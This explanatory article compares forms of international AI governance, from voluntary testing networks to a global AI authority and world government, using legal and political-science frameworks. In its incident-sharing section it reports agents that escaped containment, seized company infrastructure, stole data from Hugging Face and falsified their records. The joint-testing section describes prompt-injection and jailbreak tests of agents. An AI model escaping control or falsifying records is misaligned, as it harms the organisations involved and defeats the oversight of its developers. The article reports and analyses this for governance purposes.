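# International AI cooperation and world government: how to tell the proposals apart

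## What do international cooperation and world government mean?

International AI governance covers how countries, and sometimes companies, jointly deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Some arrangements already exist, and many more are only proposals. The proposals differ greatly in how much power they would move away from national governments, as two invented examples show.

> Governments will publish a common protocol for testing advanced AI models, and any country may use it.

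> An international agency will license every large training run on Earth, and will shut down any run that lacks a licence.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model; for the most capable models it can occupy a data centre for weeks or months. Both proposals concern advanced AI and involve many governments, so a supporter could describe either one as international cooperation. They differ in what happens when a country refuses to take part. A government that dislikes the test protocol can keep testing in its own way, or not test at all, and nobody has standing to object. Under the licensing plan, a company in a country that refuses still needs the agency's permission for a training run, so the agency makes the final decision about what happens inside a building on that country's soil. This raises harder questions, such as who would switch the machines off and what they would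 do if soldiers were guarding the building.

### Why AI prompts international proposals

Countries already cooperate on problems that none of them can solve alone. Karns and Mingst (2004), in the textbook *International Organizations*, include terrorism, epidemics, financial markets and weapons of mass destruction among these, and add that even the United States cannot manage them by itself. AI raises the same difficulty because a country can regulate the companies on its own soil, but models from elsewhere can still hurt its residents. A criminal in one country can use a model to attack a hospital's computers in another. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), people anywhere can copy and run it, and no later law can recall the copies. Weiss and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking Global Governance*, write that a state could once try to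 keep malaria out of its territory by itself, but that barriers at the border do not stop avian flu or terrorist money-laundering. Some AI harms also cross borders, but others stay local. A biased hiring tool does its damage where employers use it, so a national law can deal with it.

Countries also have a reason to cooperate because they fear slowing down alone, and they would have this reason even if AI's harms never crossed borders. Suppose two countries each believe that AI development is moving too fast for safety. If only one slows, it loses business and perhaps military advantage, while the danger shrinks very little because its rival carries on. Two companies in the same country face the same problem, but a national law can slow both at once, and no such law governs two countries. The kind of agreement that would help depends on what each side wants most. If both would rather slow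 together than win, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each mainly needs assurance that the other is really slowing, and good information may be enough. If each would rather race ahead while the other holds back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both have a reason to cheat, and a promise that nobody can check is worth little. Much of the disagreement over how strong an AI agreement must be is about which of these games the United States and China are playing.

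### States, treaties and international organisations

Under the Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States (1933), a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished states from other associations by their means, since states have pursued every imaginable end. He defined a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its own territory. Others may use force there only as far as the state allows, as when a private guard restrains a thief. Weber did not think that states run mostly on force.

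Sovereignty is a state's right to make the final decisions within its territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory", where authority is a recognised right to command as well as the strength to do it. Sovereignty also means that other states may not interfere. It need not cover every subject. Members of the European Union (EU) keep the final say over defence, but they run trade policy, and often their currency, together with EU authorities under EU law. A state can therefore give up the final say on one matter, such as AI, and remain a state. No authority stands above states, a condition that scholars of international relations call "anarchy", usually without implying disorder.

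States bind one another mainly through treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Whether a document qualifies depends on whether the parties meant to take on a legal obligation, not on its title, so a "protocol" or "pact" may be a treaty and a solemn "declaration" may not. The United States applies this test in its federal regulations, which give the Final Act of the Helsinki Conference, the 1975 accord between the Cold War blocs, as an example of a document with only political or moral weight.

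Governments routinely make non-binding commitments. The US government's submission to the United Nations' lawyers, *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, gives flexibility as a principal benefit, since governments can record a shared understanding without much procedure. Breaking such a commitment breaches no law, but the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* points to "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". Non-binding commitments can also lead to binding ones. Karns and Mingst describe how environmental agreements, such as those on ozone, often begin with a framework of principles and acquire binding protocols later, as the science improves and substitutes for the harmful chemicals appear.

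A binding treaty may still have nobody to enforce it. International law has traditionally relied on "self-help", in which the injured state presses the offender itself. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Karns and Mingst cite, found that the threat of sanctions is not a key reason why states comply with treaties. States mostly comply out of interest, habit and efficiency, and when they fail, the usual causes are vague wording or a lack of capacity. It is doubtful that this finding carries over to an AI treaty, because secretly breaking a limit on a decisive technology could bring a far larger reward than breaking a fisheries rule.

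Karns and Mingst note that treaties also cannot directly bind companies or individuals outside the EU, with war crimes and crimes against humanity as the main exceptions. This matters because companies build most advanced AI. Under an ordinary AI treaty, governments would promise each other to control their companies, and each would then pass the laws to do it. The invented licensing agency deals with the companies directly.

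The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) define an international organisation as a body set up by a treaty or similar instrument, with its own legal personality. The United Nations (UN) and the Universal Postal Union are examples. One yearbook counted about 238 intergovernmental organisations in 2003–04. Most issue recommendations and rely on peer pressure. Karns and Mingst treat the EU, which has real authority over its members in many fields, as the exception.

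### World government and global governance

World government, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), refers to "all humankind united under one common political authority". Writers have filled in that outline differently. The philosopher John Rawls meant a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. For the international lawyer Richard Falk the minimum was four features:

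- compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, according to law
- complete disarmament of states and regions
- a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws
- some form of centralised leadership

The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt applied Weber's definition of the state to the whole world, defining a world state as a global monopoly on legitimate organised violence. Together, these definitions describe a single authority over all people and most matters that can make law and enforce it against any state.

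No world government exists. The political scientist John Gerard Ruggie pointed out in a *Foreword* (2010) to a book on the UN that the General Assembly is not a world parliament and the Secretary-General is not the world's president. The idea is very old, though. Dante wanted a universal monarch to judge between kings, and in 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The distinction between such a government and a league of states is old too. Thomas Hobbes thought that individuals needed a sovereign over them but saw no equal need for one over states, and he judged leagues between states lawful and useful for as long as they lasted. Immanuel Kant proposed a federation for peace that would preserve each member's freedom and would not "aim to acquire any power like that of a state".

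The world today has global governance, meaning rules but no world government. Rosenau (1992), in *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics*, gives the standard account of the difference. Government and governance are both systems of rule, but government has police powers behind it, while governance rests on shared goals and may have no police. Rosenau's examples of settled world routines include postal and passport procedures, which work every day without a world post office or border force. A government can keep functioning when most people oppose its policies. Governance, in Rosenau's account, works only if the majority accepts it, or at least the most powerful of those it affects, so a test protocol that the United States and China both ignored would have little effect.

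Writers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Weiss and Wilkinson describe global governance as the provision of "government-like services in the absence of world government", but complain that writers also use the phrase for international organisations in general, for almost any change since the Cold War, and even as a synonym for world government. Robert Cox, another scholar they quote, treated world government as one hypothetical form of global governance, the hierarchical one. They also quote the historian Joseph Baratta, who observed that in the 1990s "global governance" became the acceptable term among reformers who wished to avoid echoes of the world-government movement of the 1940s. Critics who consider the phrase a euphemism therefore have some historical support. "World government" is used loosely too. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008),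 Campbell Craig counted support for any international authority able to tackle problems beyond the reach of nation-states as part of the idea's revival. On that usage, a disease-control agency with modest powers might qualify, and the term would no longer help tell proposals apart.

### The four kinds of proposal

Proposals for AI are easier to compare by the powers they would create than by the terms they use. They fall into four kinds.

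| Kind | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Shared standards, information exchange or joint testing that no one can compel a state to accept | The common test protocol |
| Binding limits with inspection | Rules on AI that states accept by agreement and let others check, while states keep the power to enforce them | A treaty that caps the size of training runs and admits foreign inspectors to data centres |
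| Global AI authority | An international body that itself licenses, owns, runs or stops advanced AI development; its power covers AI alone | The licensing agency |
| World government | A single authority over all people and most matters, able to make and enforce law against any state | A world parliament whose laws on AI sit beside its laws on tax and arms |

Real proposals do not always fit neatly into one row, and placing them requires checking who decides, who enforces and who may leave. Readers most often miss the boundary between the last two rows. A global AI authority would be a drastic step, far beyond anything the postal union does, but it would not be a world government, because it would govern only one subject. Of the features on Falk's list, the licensing agency would have a leadership and the power to make and enforce rules, but only for AI. It would not settle border disputes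 or disarm armies, and its member countries would still set their own taxes and run their own courts.

International law already limits international organisations to the powers that states give them for particular common purposes. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether using nuclear weapons would breach states' legal obligations, given the effects on health. In its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* the Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. It reasoned that international organisations, unlike states, have no "general competence", so the WHO could prepare for the medical consequences of a nuclear attack but could not ask whether the attack was lawful, which was not a health question.

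The limits of a subject can be unclear, however. Under the same opinion, organisations may have "implied" powers, which their founding treaties do not spell out but which they need for their work. One of the dissenting judges, Christopher Weeramantry, thought the nuclear question was clearly within the WHO's concerns. AI is a broader subject than health. It is used in banking, medicine and defence, and a body in charge of "AI" without further definition could find a reason to rule on any of them. A remit limited to training runs above a stated size would be much harder to expand.

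Wendt's definition raises a different difficulty, because it depends on force and hardly at all on how much the state governs. His world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and could even let countries keep their armies, so long as it could command and enforce a collective response to threats. By that standard, what happens when a powerful country defies an AI authority matters more than how many policy areas the authority covers. If the authority can only ask its members to cut off trade or chip supplies, the members still hold the force. If it had troops of its own that could seize a data centre from a nuclear-armed state, it would have much of what Weber thought made a state, even if its official remit were narrow.

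## How can a proposal be placed between the two?

The name of a proposed body reveals little about its power. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models according to what each would do, such as building scientific consensus, running joint research or enforcing standards. But a body that "enforces standards" might only publish a list of countries that fall short, or it might send inspectors backed by soldiers. Placing a proposal between cooperation and world government therefore requires describing the body's power, and political scientists have developed two ways to do this for existing organisations.

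### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe international arrangements by three properties:

- obligation, meaning that a rule binds states in law
- precision, meaning that the rule leaves little doubt about what it requires, permits or forbids
- delegation, meaning that states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules

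Each property runs from weak to strong, and an arrangement can be strong in one and weak in another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise but not binding. The intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is strong in all three, partly because WTO tribunals rule on disputes about it.

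Obligation matters because a state that breaks a binding rule owes reparation, and the injured state may retaliate within limits. Drafters can weaken a rule in many ways while keeping it binding. The UN climate convention requires action only after a country has considered its own priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

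The effect of a vague rule depends on who has authority to interpret it. If no outsider does, each state reads the rule to suit itself, but if an international body does, the vagueness makes that body stronger. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, banned price-fixing by name but also banned any agreement that distorted competition, and the European courts and Commission built a large body of law on that general phrase. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime to avoid delegating broad powers. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) therefore warns that a precise text may be highly legalised and yet delegate little.

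An AI treaty might write a compute threshold into its text, meaning a set amount of training computation that triggers its rules, and leave its agency little to decide. Another might forbid "unsafe" training and let an agency judge what is unsafe, which would give the agency far more power even though the text is shorter.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance by states and how much the rules demand out of their definition of legalisation. They also rejected the older view that law needs a sovereign able to coerce, since almost no international institution would pass that test. Their definition suits the study of treaties, but a high score for legalisation does not bring an arrangement close to government. The WTO agreement, for example, scores high even though the WTO has no police.

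### Pooling and delegation

A state can lose the final say to an organisation's staff or to other states. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) uses "delegation" for a grant of authority to an independent body, in practice mainly the permanent staff, or secretariat. It uses "pooling" for joint decisions by member states under rules that remove each one's veto. The political scientist David Lake, whom the paper quotes, points out that staff may pursue their own agenda, while under pooling a state may be outvoted. He thinks much of the concern about international organisations is really about pooling.

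Hooghe and Marks scored the formal rules of 72 organisations as they stood in 2010. They scored delegation by checking whether the secretariat could take the initiative in nine matters, including proposing policy, drafting the budget and starting the suspension of a member. They scored pooling by looking at final decisions in six matters, giving full marks where a simple majority could bind all members without each country having to ratify the result. The two scores were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02.

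The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, is in the top tenth for pooling because its members decide by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts laws and can take members to court, but every member has kept its veto. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both pooling and delegation. Of the 72 organisations, the EU has the most delegation, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank have the most pooling. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues later published yearly scores for 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010 in *Measuring International Authority* (2017).

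Their finding about subject matter bears directly on world government. An organisation with a single task typically drops unanimity in three or four of the six matters, while one that covers 20 policy areas typically keeps it in all but one. Broad organisations delegate more, however, because they have more need of staff to prepare decisions. Hooghe and Marks argue that governments keep their vetoes in broad organisations because such a body may one day vote on something that brings down a government at home. In 1965 President de Gaulle brought the European Community to a standstill because he feared that other members would outvote France on farm policy.

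If the pattern holds for AI, states would accept majority votes more readily in a body confined to AI than in a world parliament. But it may not hold. The study compares organisations at one date, so it cannot show what would happen if a body's remit grew. AI is also an unusual case because it is nominally a single subject but has unclear limits.

### Seven questions for a proposal

Neither scheme was designed to tell cooperation from government, and neither covers force in much depth. Combining them with Weber's point about force gives seven questions to ask about the text of any proposal.

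1. Is it binding? "Shall" usually binds and "endeavour to" barely does. Escape clauses can undo a firm promise made a page earlier.
2. How wide is its subject? It also matters who settles arguments about what the subject includes.
3. Who decides, and can a state be outvoted? Staff, judges or governments may decide. Where governments vote, some may have a veto that others lack.
4. Who inspects? A state may report on itself, admit a rival's inspectors or admit an independent body's staff. A state that can refuse a visit has given up much less.
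5. Who punishes, and with whose force? The penalty may be a lost vote, trade sanctions that members impose, or arrest by officers who answer to the body itself.
6. Does the body own or run the technology? If it operates the only large data centres, it can stop work without punishing anyone. A body whose licence everyone else needs has nearly as much control.
7. Can a state leave? The notice period matters, and so does what the state would lose by going.

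These answers place most proposals in one of the four kinds. If the text doesn't bind states, the proposal is for voluntary cooperation. If it does, the proposal is for binding limits, or for a global AI authority if the body itself would control the technology. World government requires more, and some existing bodies show how much more.

### Four existing bodies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aircraft, pilots and air traffic control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects countries under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The UN Security Council deals with threats to peace, and the EU makes shared laws for its member states.

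| Question | ICAO | OPCW | UN Security Council | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Treaty yes, but states may file differences from its standards | Yes | Yes, when the Council so decides | Yes |
| Subject | Civil aviation | Chemical weapons | International peace and security | Trade, farming, competition and many other fields |
| Who decides? Can a state be outvoted? | 36 states, by vote; yes | 41 states, usually by consensus; yes | 15 states; yes, except the five with a veto | Mostly ministers and an elected parliament; yes, in many fields |
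| Who inspects? | ICAO audits states, and states check airlines | Its own inspectors | Teams it sets up for a case | The European Commission and national authorities |
| Who punishes, and with whose force? | States lose votes, and members close their airspace to an airline | Members lose rights, and grave cases go to the UN | Members apply sanctions and supply troops | EU judges impose fines, and national police and courts enforce the law |
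| Owns or runs the technology? | No, except airports that a state asks it to provide | No | No | Rarely; it owns the Galileo navigation satellites |
| Can a state leave? | Yes, with a year's notice | Yes, with 90 days' notice | The UN Charter has no exit clause | Yes, as the United Kingdom did in 2020 |

Most of ICAO's 193 members have no seat on the Council, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. According to the reference entry *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*, no state has a veto. A country that disagrees with a standard may keep its own rule but must notify ICAO of the difference. On its website, ICAO describes carrying out its standards as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of states.

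Its power over disputes is stronger. When two members disagree about the aviation treaty and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, the Council decides, subject to appeal. Under the penalties reproduced in ICAO's *Settlement of disputes under Chapter XVIII of the Chicago Convention*, every member undertakes to close its airspace to an airline that defies a final decision, and the Assembly "shall" suspend the votes of a state in default. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses "may" instead, so it is safer to rely on the treaty's text than on a summary. Members enforce the airspace ban themselves, and ICAO does not ground any planes.

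The OPCW is strongest on inspection. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection", and according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, only a three-quarters majority of the council can stop it. The council has 41 seats, so a suspected country would need 31 votes to keep the inspectors out. States can also be outvoted on important matters. In June 2018, members voted by 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to let the organisation assign blame for chemical attacks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

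Its penalties are much weaker. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may restrict or suspend a violator's rights and privileges, and they refer the gravest cases to the UN. Article VIII rules out expulsion, so a violator stays under inspection. When countries missed their deadlines for destroying old stocks, the organisation used what *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017) describes as an informal noncompliance procedure.

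The Security Council can do things that no other international body can. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it imposed weapons inspections on Iraq and required it to destroy weapons and pay compensation. Abbott and colleagues also cite the tribunals it created for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, which convicted national officials of genocide and other crimes. The Council can cut a country's air links, and *Refining Aviation Sanctions from an Air Law Perspective* notes that ICAO must then assist. The UN Charter gives members no right to resign. Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving, and returned the next year.

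The UN Security Council has no army and relies on member states to supply troops. Its powers also vary with the country concerned. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any substantive decision, so for them the Council is closer to a voluntary forum, while for Iraq in 1991 it was closer to a government. A proposal to put AI under the Security Council would therefore bind most of the world but leave the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, free to refuse.

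The EU has the strongest law of the four. Abbott and colleagues place much of European Community law near full legalisation, alongside developed national legal systems. Companies and citizens can bring disputes under it to the European Court through national courts. The court can also fine member states. But the EU has no police force that could make a national government obey. It relies on national police and judges to carry out its law, and any member state may leave.

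### Why one score is not enough

Each of these bodies is strong in some respects and weak in others. Recent work on arms control illustrates the problem with adding up the answers to rank proposals on a single line from cooperation to world government.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores how strictly 31 arms control agreements check compliance. The scores combine six variables, including the number of inspection methods, how much inspectors can see, whether inspections happen automatically and whether inspectors are independent of the parties. The researchers gave some variables more weight than others, and built a tool that lets users change the weights and see how the rankings shift. Each agreement's score therefore depends partly on a judgement about what matters, which readers cannot see in the final ranking.

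With the weights that Wan and colleagues chose, START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest, at 58.69 out of 100. The ban on biological weapons scored 18.82 because it has no negotiated system of verification. START I was very intrusive, but the two sides inspected each other, no international agency had authority over them, and either could withdraw. A scale that measured only intrusion would place the treaty far towards world government, although it gave no power to a global body. A critic could likewise mistake an AI treaty that put foreign inspectors in data centres for a move towards world government.

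### Which combination makes a government?

A body is a government if it covers a wide range of subjects, can compel its members, has its own armed force and gives members no way to leave. The EU covers a wide range of subjects and can compel its members within them. The Security Council can compel most states, and they have no agreed way to leave. Neither has its own armed force. A worldwide body with the EU's range of subjects, the Council's hold over states and its own troops would be a world government under almost any definition.

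Exit is the least reliable of the four features, because some states allow parts of themselves to leave. The British government agreed that Scotland could vote on independence in 2014, and the United Kingdom remained a state. The range of subjects covered separates a world government from a global AI authority, except on Wendt's definition, which is based on force.

Force is the hardest to judge because an organisation can rely on its members' police. As long as national police carry out the organisation's orders, its lack of officers may make little difference from day to day. It matters when a national government tells its police to stop. EU institutions can then fine the country or withhold money, but they cannot arrest its ministers, whereas a national government can usually arrest the leaders of a rebellious province. The useful test for an AI proposal is therefore what would happen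 if a powerful member ordered its officials to ignore a ruling.

### When a voluntary standard is hard to refuse

The seven questions concern formal powers, but countries can face pressure to comply without them. Albisinni (2022) observes that ICAO's aviation standards are highly effective although they are "not formally binding". Part of the reason is that, under the treaty, countries need not recognise another country's certificate of airworthiness unless the rules behind it meet the international minimum. An aircraft whose certificate records a shortfall may enter another country only with that country's permission. A government can notify ICAO that its rules differ and let its substandard planes fly at home, but an airline that wants to fly abroad has a strong reason to meet the standard.

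AI standards could work in the same way. Suppose a group of rich countries adopts a common voluntary test for advanced models, open to all, and each country then bans the sale of untested models in its own market. Companies from outside the group would have to take the test to sell there, even though their own countries had signed nothing. *International AI Institutions* mentions a related pattern, the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread abroad without a treaty because foreign firms adapt to them. The review lists it under national regulation with effects abroad, separately from proposals for new institutions.

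Judged by the seven questions, the test standard still looks like voluntary cooperation. It covers a narrow subject, no international body inspects or punishes, and any country can stay out. Governments impose the penalty through control of their own markets, which is an ordinary use of sovereignty. A country that stays out can still allow untested models in its own market, and nobody enters its territory to close a data centre.

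Critics can fairly object that a poor country dependent on exports has no real choice. In one respect it is worse off than an ICAO member that is outvoted, because it had no vote at all. International organisations use this kind of pressure too. Abbott and colleagues point out that some enforce rules by granting or denying benefits, and that financial institutions have the most leverage of this sort. A government that badly needs an IMF loan may find the loan's conditions harder to refuse than many treaties. But the objection is about unequal bargaining power, which can exist without a world government. Here a group of rich states is applying the pressure, and calling the arrangement a world government would hide that.

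The case changes if the pressure affects what a country can do at home. Suppose the same group also refuses to sell advanced AI chips to any country that rejects the test, and no one else can make them. The outsider then cannot train a leading model even for its own use, and the standard works much like a licence. The licence would still come from a group of states rather than a global body, and it would last only until someone else learned to make the chips. The formal answers would be the same as before, so a reader has to ask what a country would lose by refusing, who would impose that loss, and whether the country could still develop AI within its own borders.

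## What do proposals for voluntary cooperation ask of states?

A government that joins a voluntary scheme gives up some staff time, money and information, and it can stop whenever it likes. In AI, most of this work consists of writing shared standards, exchanging information about incidents and risks, and testing the same models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already does some of each. It links government bodies that test AI models in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator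 in December 2025.

### Writing a shared standard

AI companies measure danger in different ways. According to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Government testers face a similar problem, because two institutes can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores if one words its prompts better or gives the model more attempts.

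In July 2026 the network published its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under the guide, a tester first decides what the evaluation is for, such as comparing two models or judging whether one could help with hacking, and defines exactly which ability to measure. The tester then chooses existing tests. A test on which all the strongest models do well cannot tell them apart, and a model that met the questions during training may score better than it should. When setting the procedure, the tester should keep the scoring rules the same for every model but may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's abilities. If an AI model does the grading, the tester checks a sample of its grades against human judgement.

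The guide gives non-binding advice to outside evaluators. NAAIMES left out tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Two governments could therefore follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether to allow the model on the market. A common method makes it easier to agree on a common limit, but someone would still have to set it. The members plan to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

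### Exchanging information on incidents and risks

Countries can learn from AI failures in other countries. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an attack in the spring of 2026 by about 1,200 of OpenAI's own agents. They escaped their digital containers and took over part of the company's infrastructure. They then used a message board to plan a break-in at Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models, stole private information there and falsified the records of what they had done. Anyone else running similar agents would want to know how they escaped and altered the records.

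To pass on such warnings, governments first agree what counts as an incident and which incidents to report. A company then tells its own government what happened, or a government institute discovers it. That government removes personal data, trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker, and sends the rest to the others. Each recipient checks its own systems and decides what to do. No government has to accept another's judgement at any point. The company's report is the weak step, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government without a domestic reporting law may have little to pass on.

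Some researchers consider this the most promising job for a global body. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says that countries should handle whatever they can at home. Schüür argues that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders. It could monitor incidents, for example, so that each country need not build its own detection system.

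Governments can also exchange the results of their tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI's summary, it makes exceptions for test questions about chemical, biological or nuclear hazards and for details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help criminals, and developers' models might learn the answers to the questions in training. The exceptions cover much of what other governments would most like to know, so a useful exchange would need private channels between governments that trust one another. Such channels are easier for Britain and Canada to set up than for the United States and China.

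### Testing the same model together

Joint testing takes more work than the other two activities. The network's larger exercises ran roughly as follows:

1. The institutes agree on the risks to study and choose the models.
2. They collect test questions, mostly from public sets, and translate them. Native speakers check the translations.
3. A lead institute puts the questions to the models and records the answers.
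4. Another AI model, the "judge", grades the answers, and human annotators in each country grade them too.
5. The institutes compare the grades and publish what they learned about testing.

The network has published three exercises.

| | Pilot (November 2024) | Multilingual exercise (June 2025) | Agent exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and United Kingdom |
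| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four, all unnamed |
| Tests | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks, and sets of hacking puzzles |
| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot as a proof of concept before the network's first meeting. The pilot tested a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, concluded that testing in many languages is feasible but that institutes must first align their methods.

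The multilingual exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, though both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions, so a tester who looked only for a warning would have counted those answers as safe.

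Agents did much worse. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models simulated tools and tasks such as finding a fake passport, or reading a file with a hidden instruction to send away the user's money. Human annotators passed the larger model on 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14 to 35%, while the best results in the earlier exercise had reached about 99%. These low pass rates overstate the danger because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The institutes ran each test only once, and a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Developers have since released far more capable agents than these 2025 models.

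The findings about method should last longer. The two AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case they treated an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Canada's team noticed that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, which a government testing only in English could not have found. The team attributed this to incompetence, since the agents often could not operate the tools in Farsi, and it expects them to become less safe as they improve.

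The UK-led cybersecurity half of the exercise led to a similar warning. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Those faults may have made the agents look weaker than they were, which is the more dangerous error for a government deciding whether a model can hack.

None of this put pressure on developers. Both 2025 reports treat the results as secondary to the methods. The agent report leaves its models unnamed, and the multilingual report names its two models but does not disclose which one earned which score. The network also could not require members to take part. The United States helped lead the pilot and remains a member, but neither later report lists it among the participants.

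Even governments that took part did not do so on equal terms. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the records of all three exercises and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools every time. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the accompanying tools for the agent exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model. The same is true of Canada, a rich country, so poverty alone does not explain the pattern. Kenya also had no control over the AI judges, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and part of the work to lead. They acknowledge that published records cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. A state that cannot repeat a test has to trust the lead institutes' result, and this dependence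 can grow without any transfer of legal power.

### What the new bodies and declarations can compel

The UN's efforts include far more countries and do less technical work. Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. In its 2024 report, the body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. In August 2025, Stokel-Walker reports, the General Assembly created two smaller initiatives, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, and the panel presented its first report.

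Neither body can make a government do anything. The panel can publish a finding that a kind of model is dangerous, but states can ignore it. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the UN is unlikely to change anything materially in the short run. States could strengthen the two bodies when they review them in 2027 or 2028, but Oweke thinks any larger UN role depends on persuading the US government, "an extremely uphill task".

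On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot order them to do so. "Independent oversight" could mean anything from a panel that writes reports to a staff of inspectors, so we cannot tell which of the four kinds of proposal this is until governments write a text.

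Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each signatory decides for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise of alerts may prove more useful than the promise of testing, because a signatory that hides a serious incident will find it hard to argue that it kept its word.

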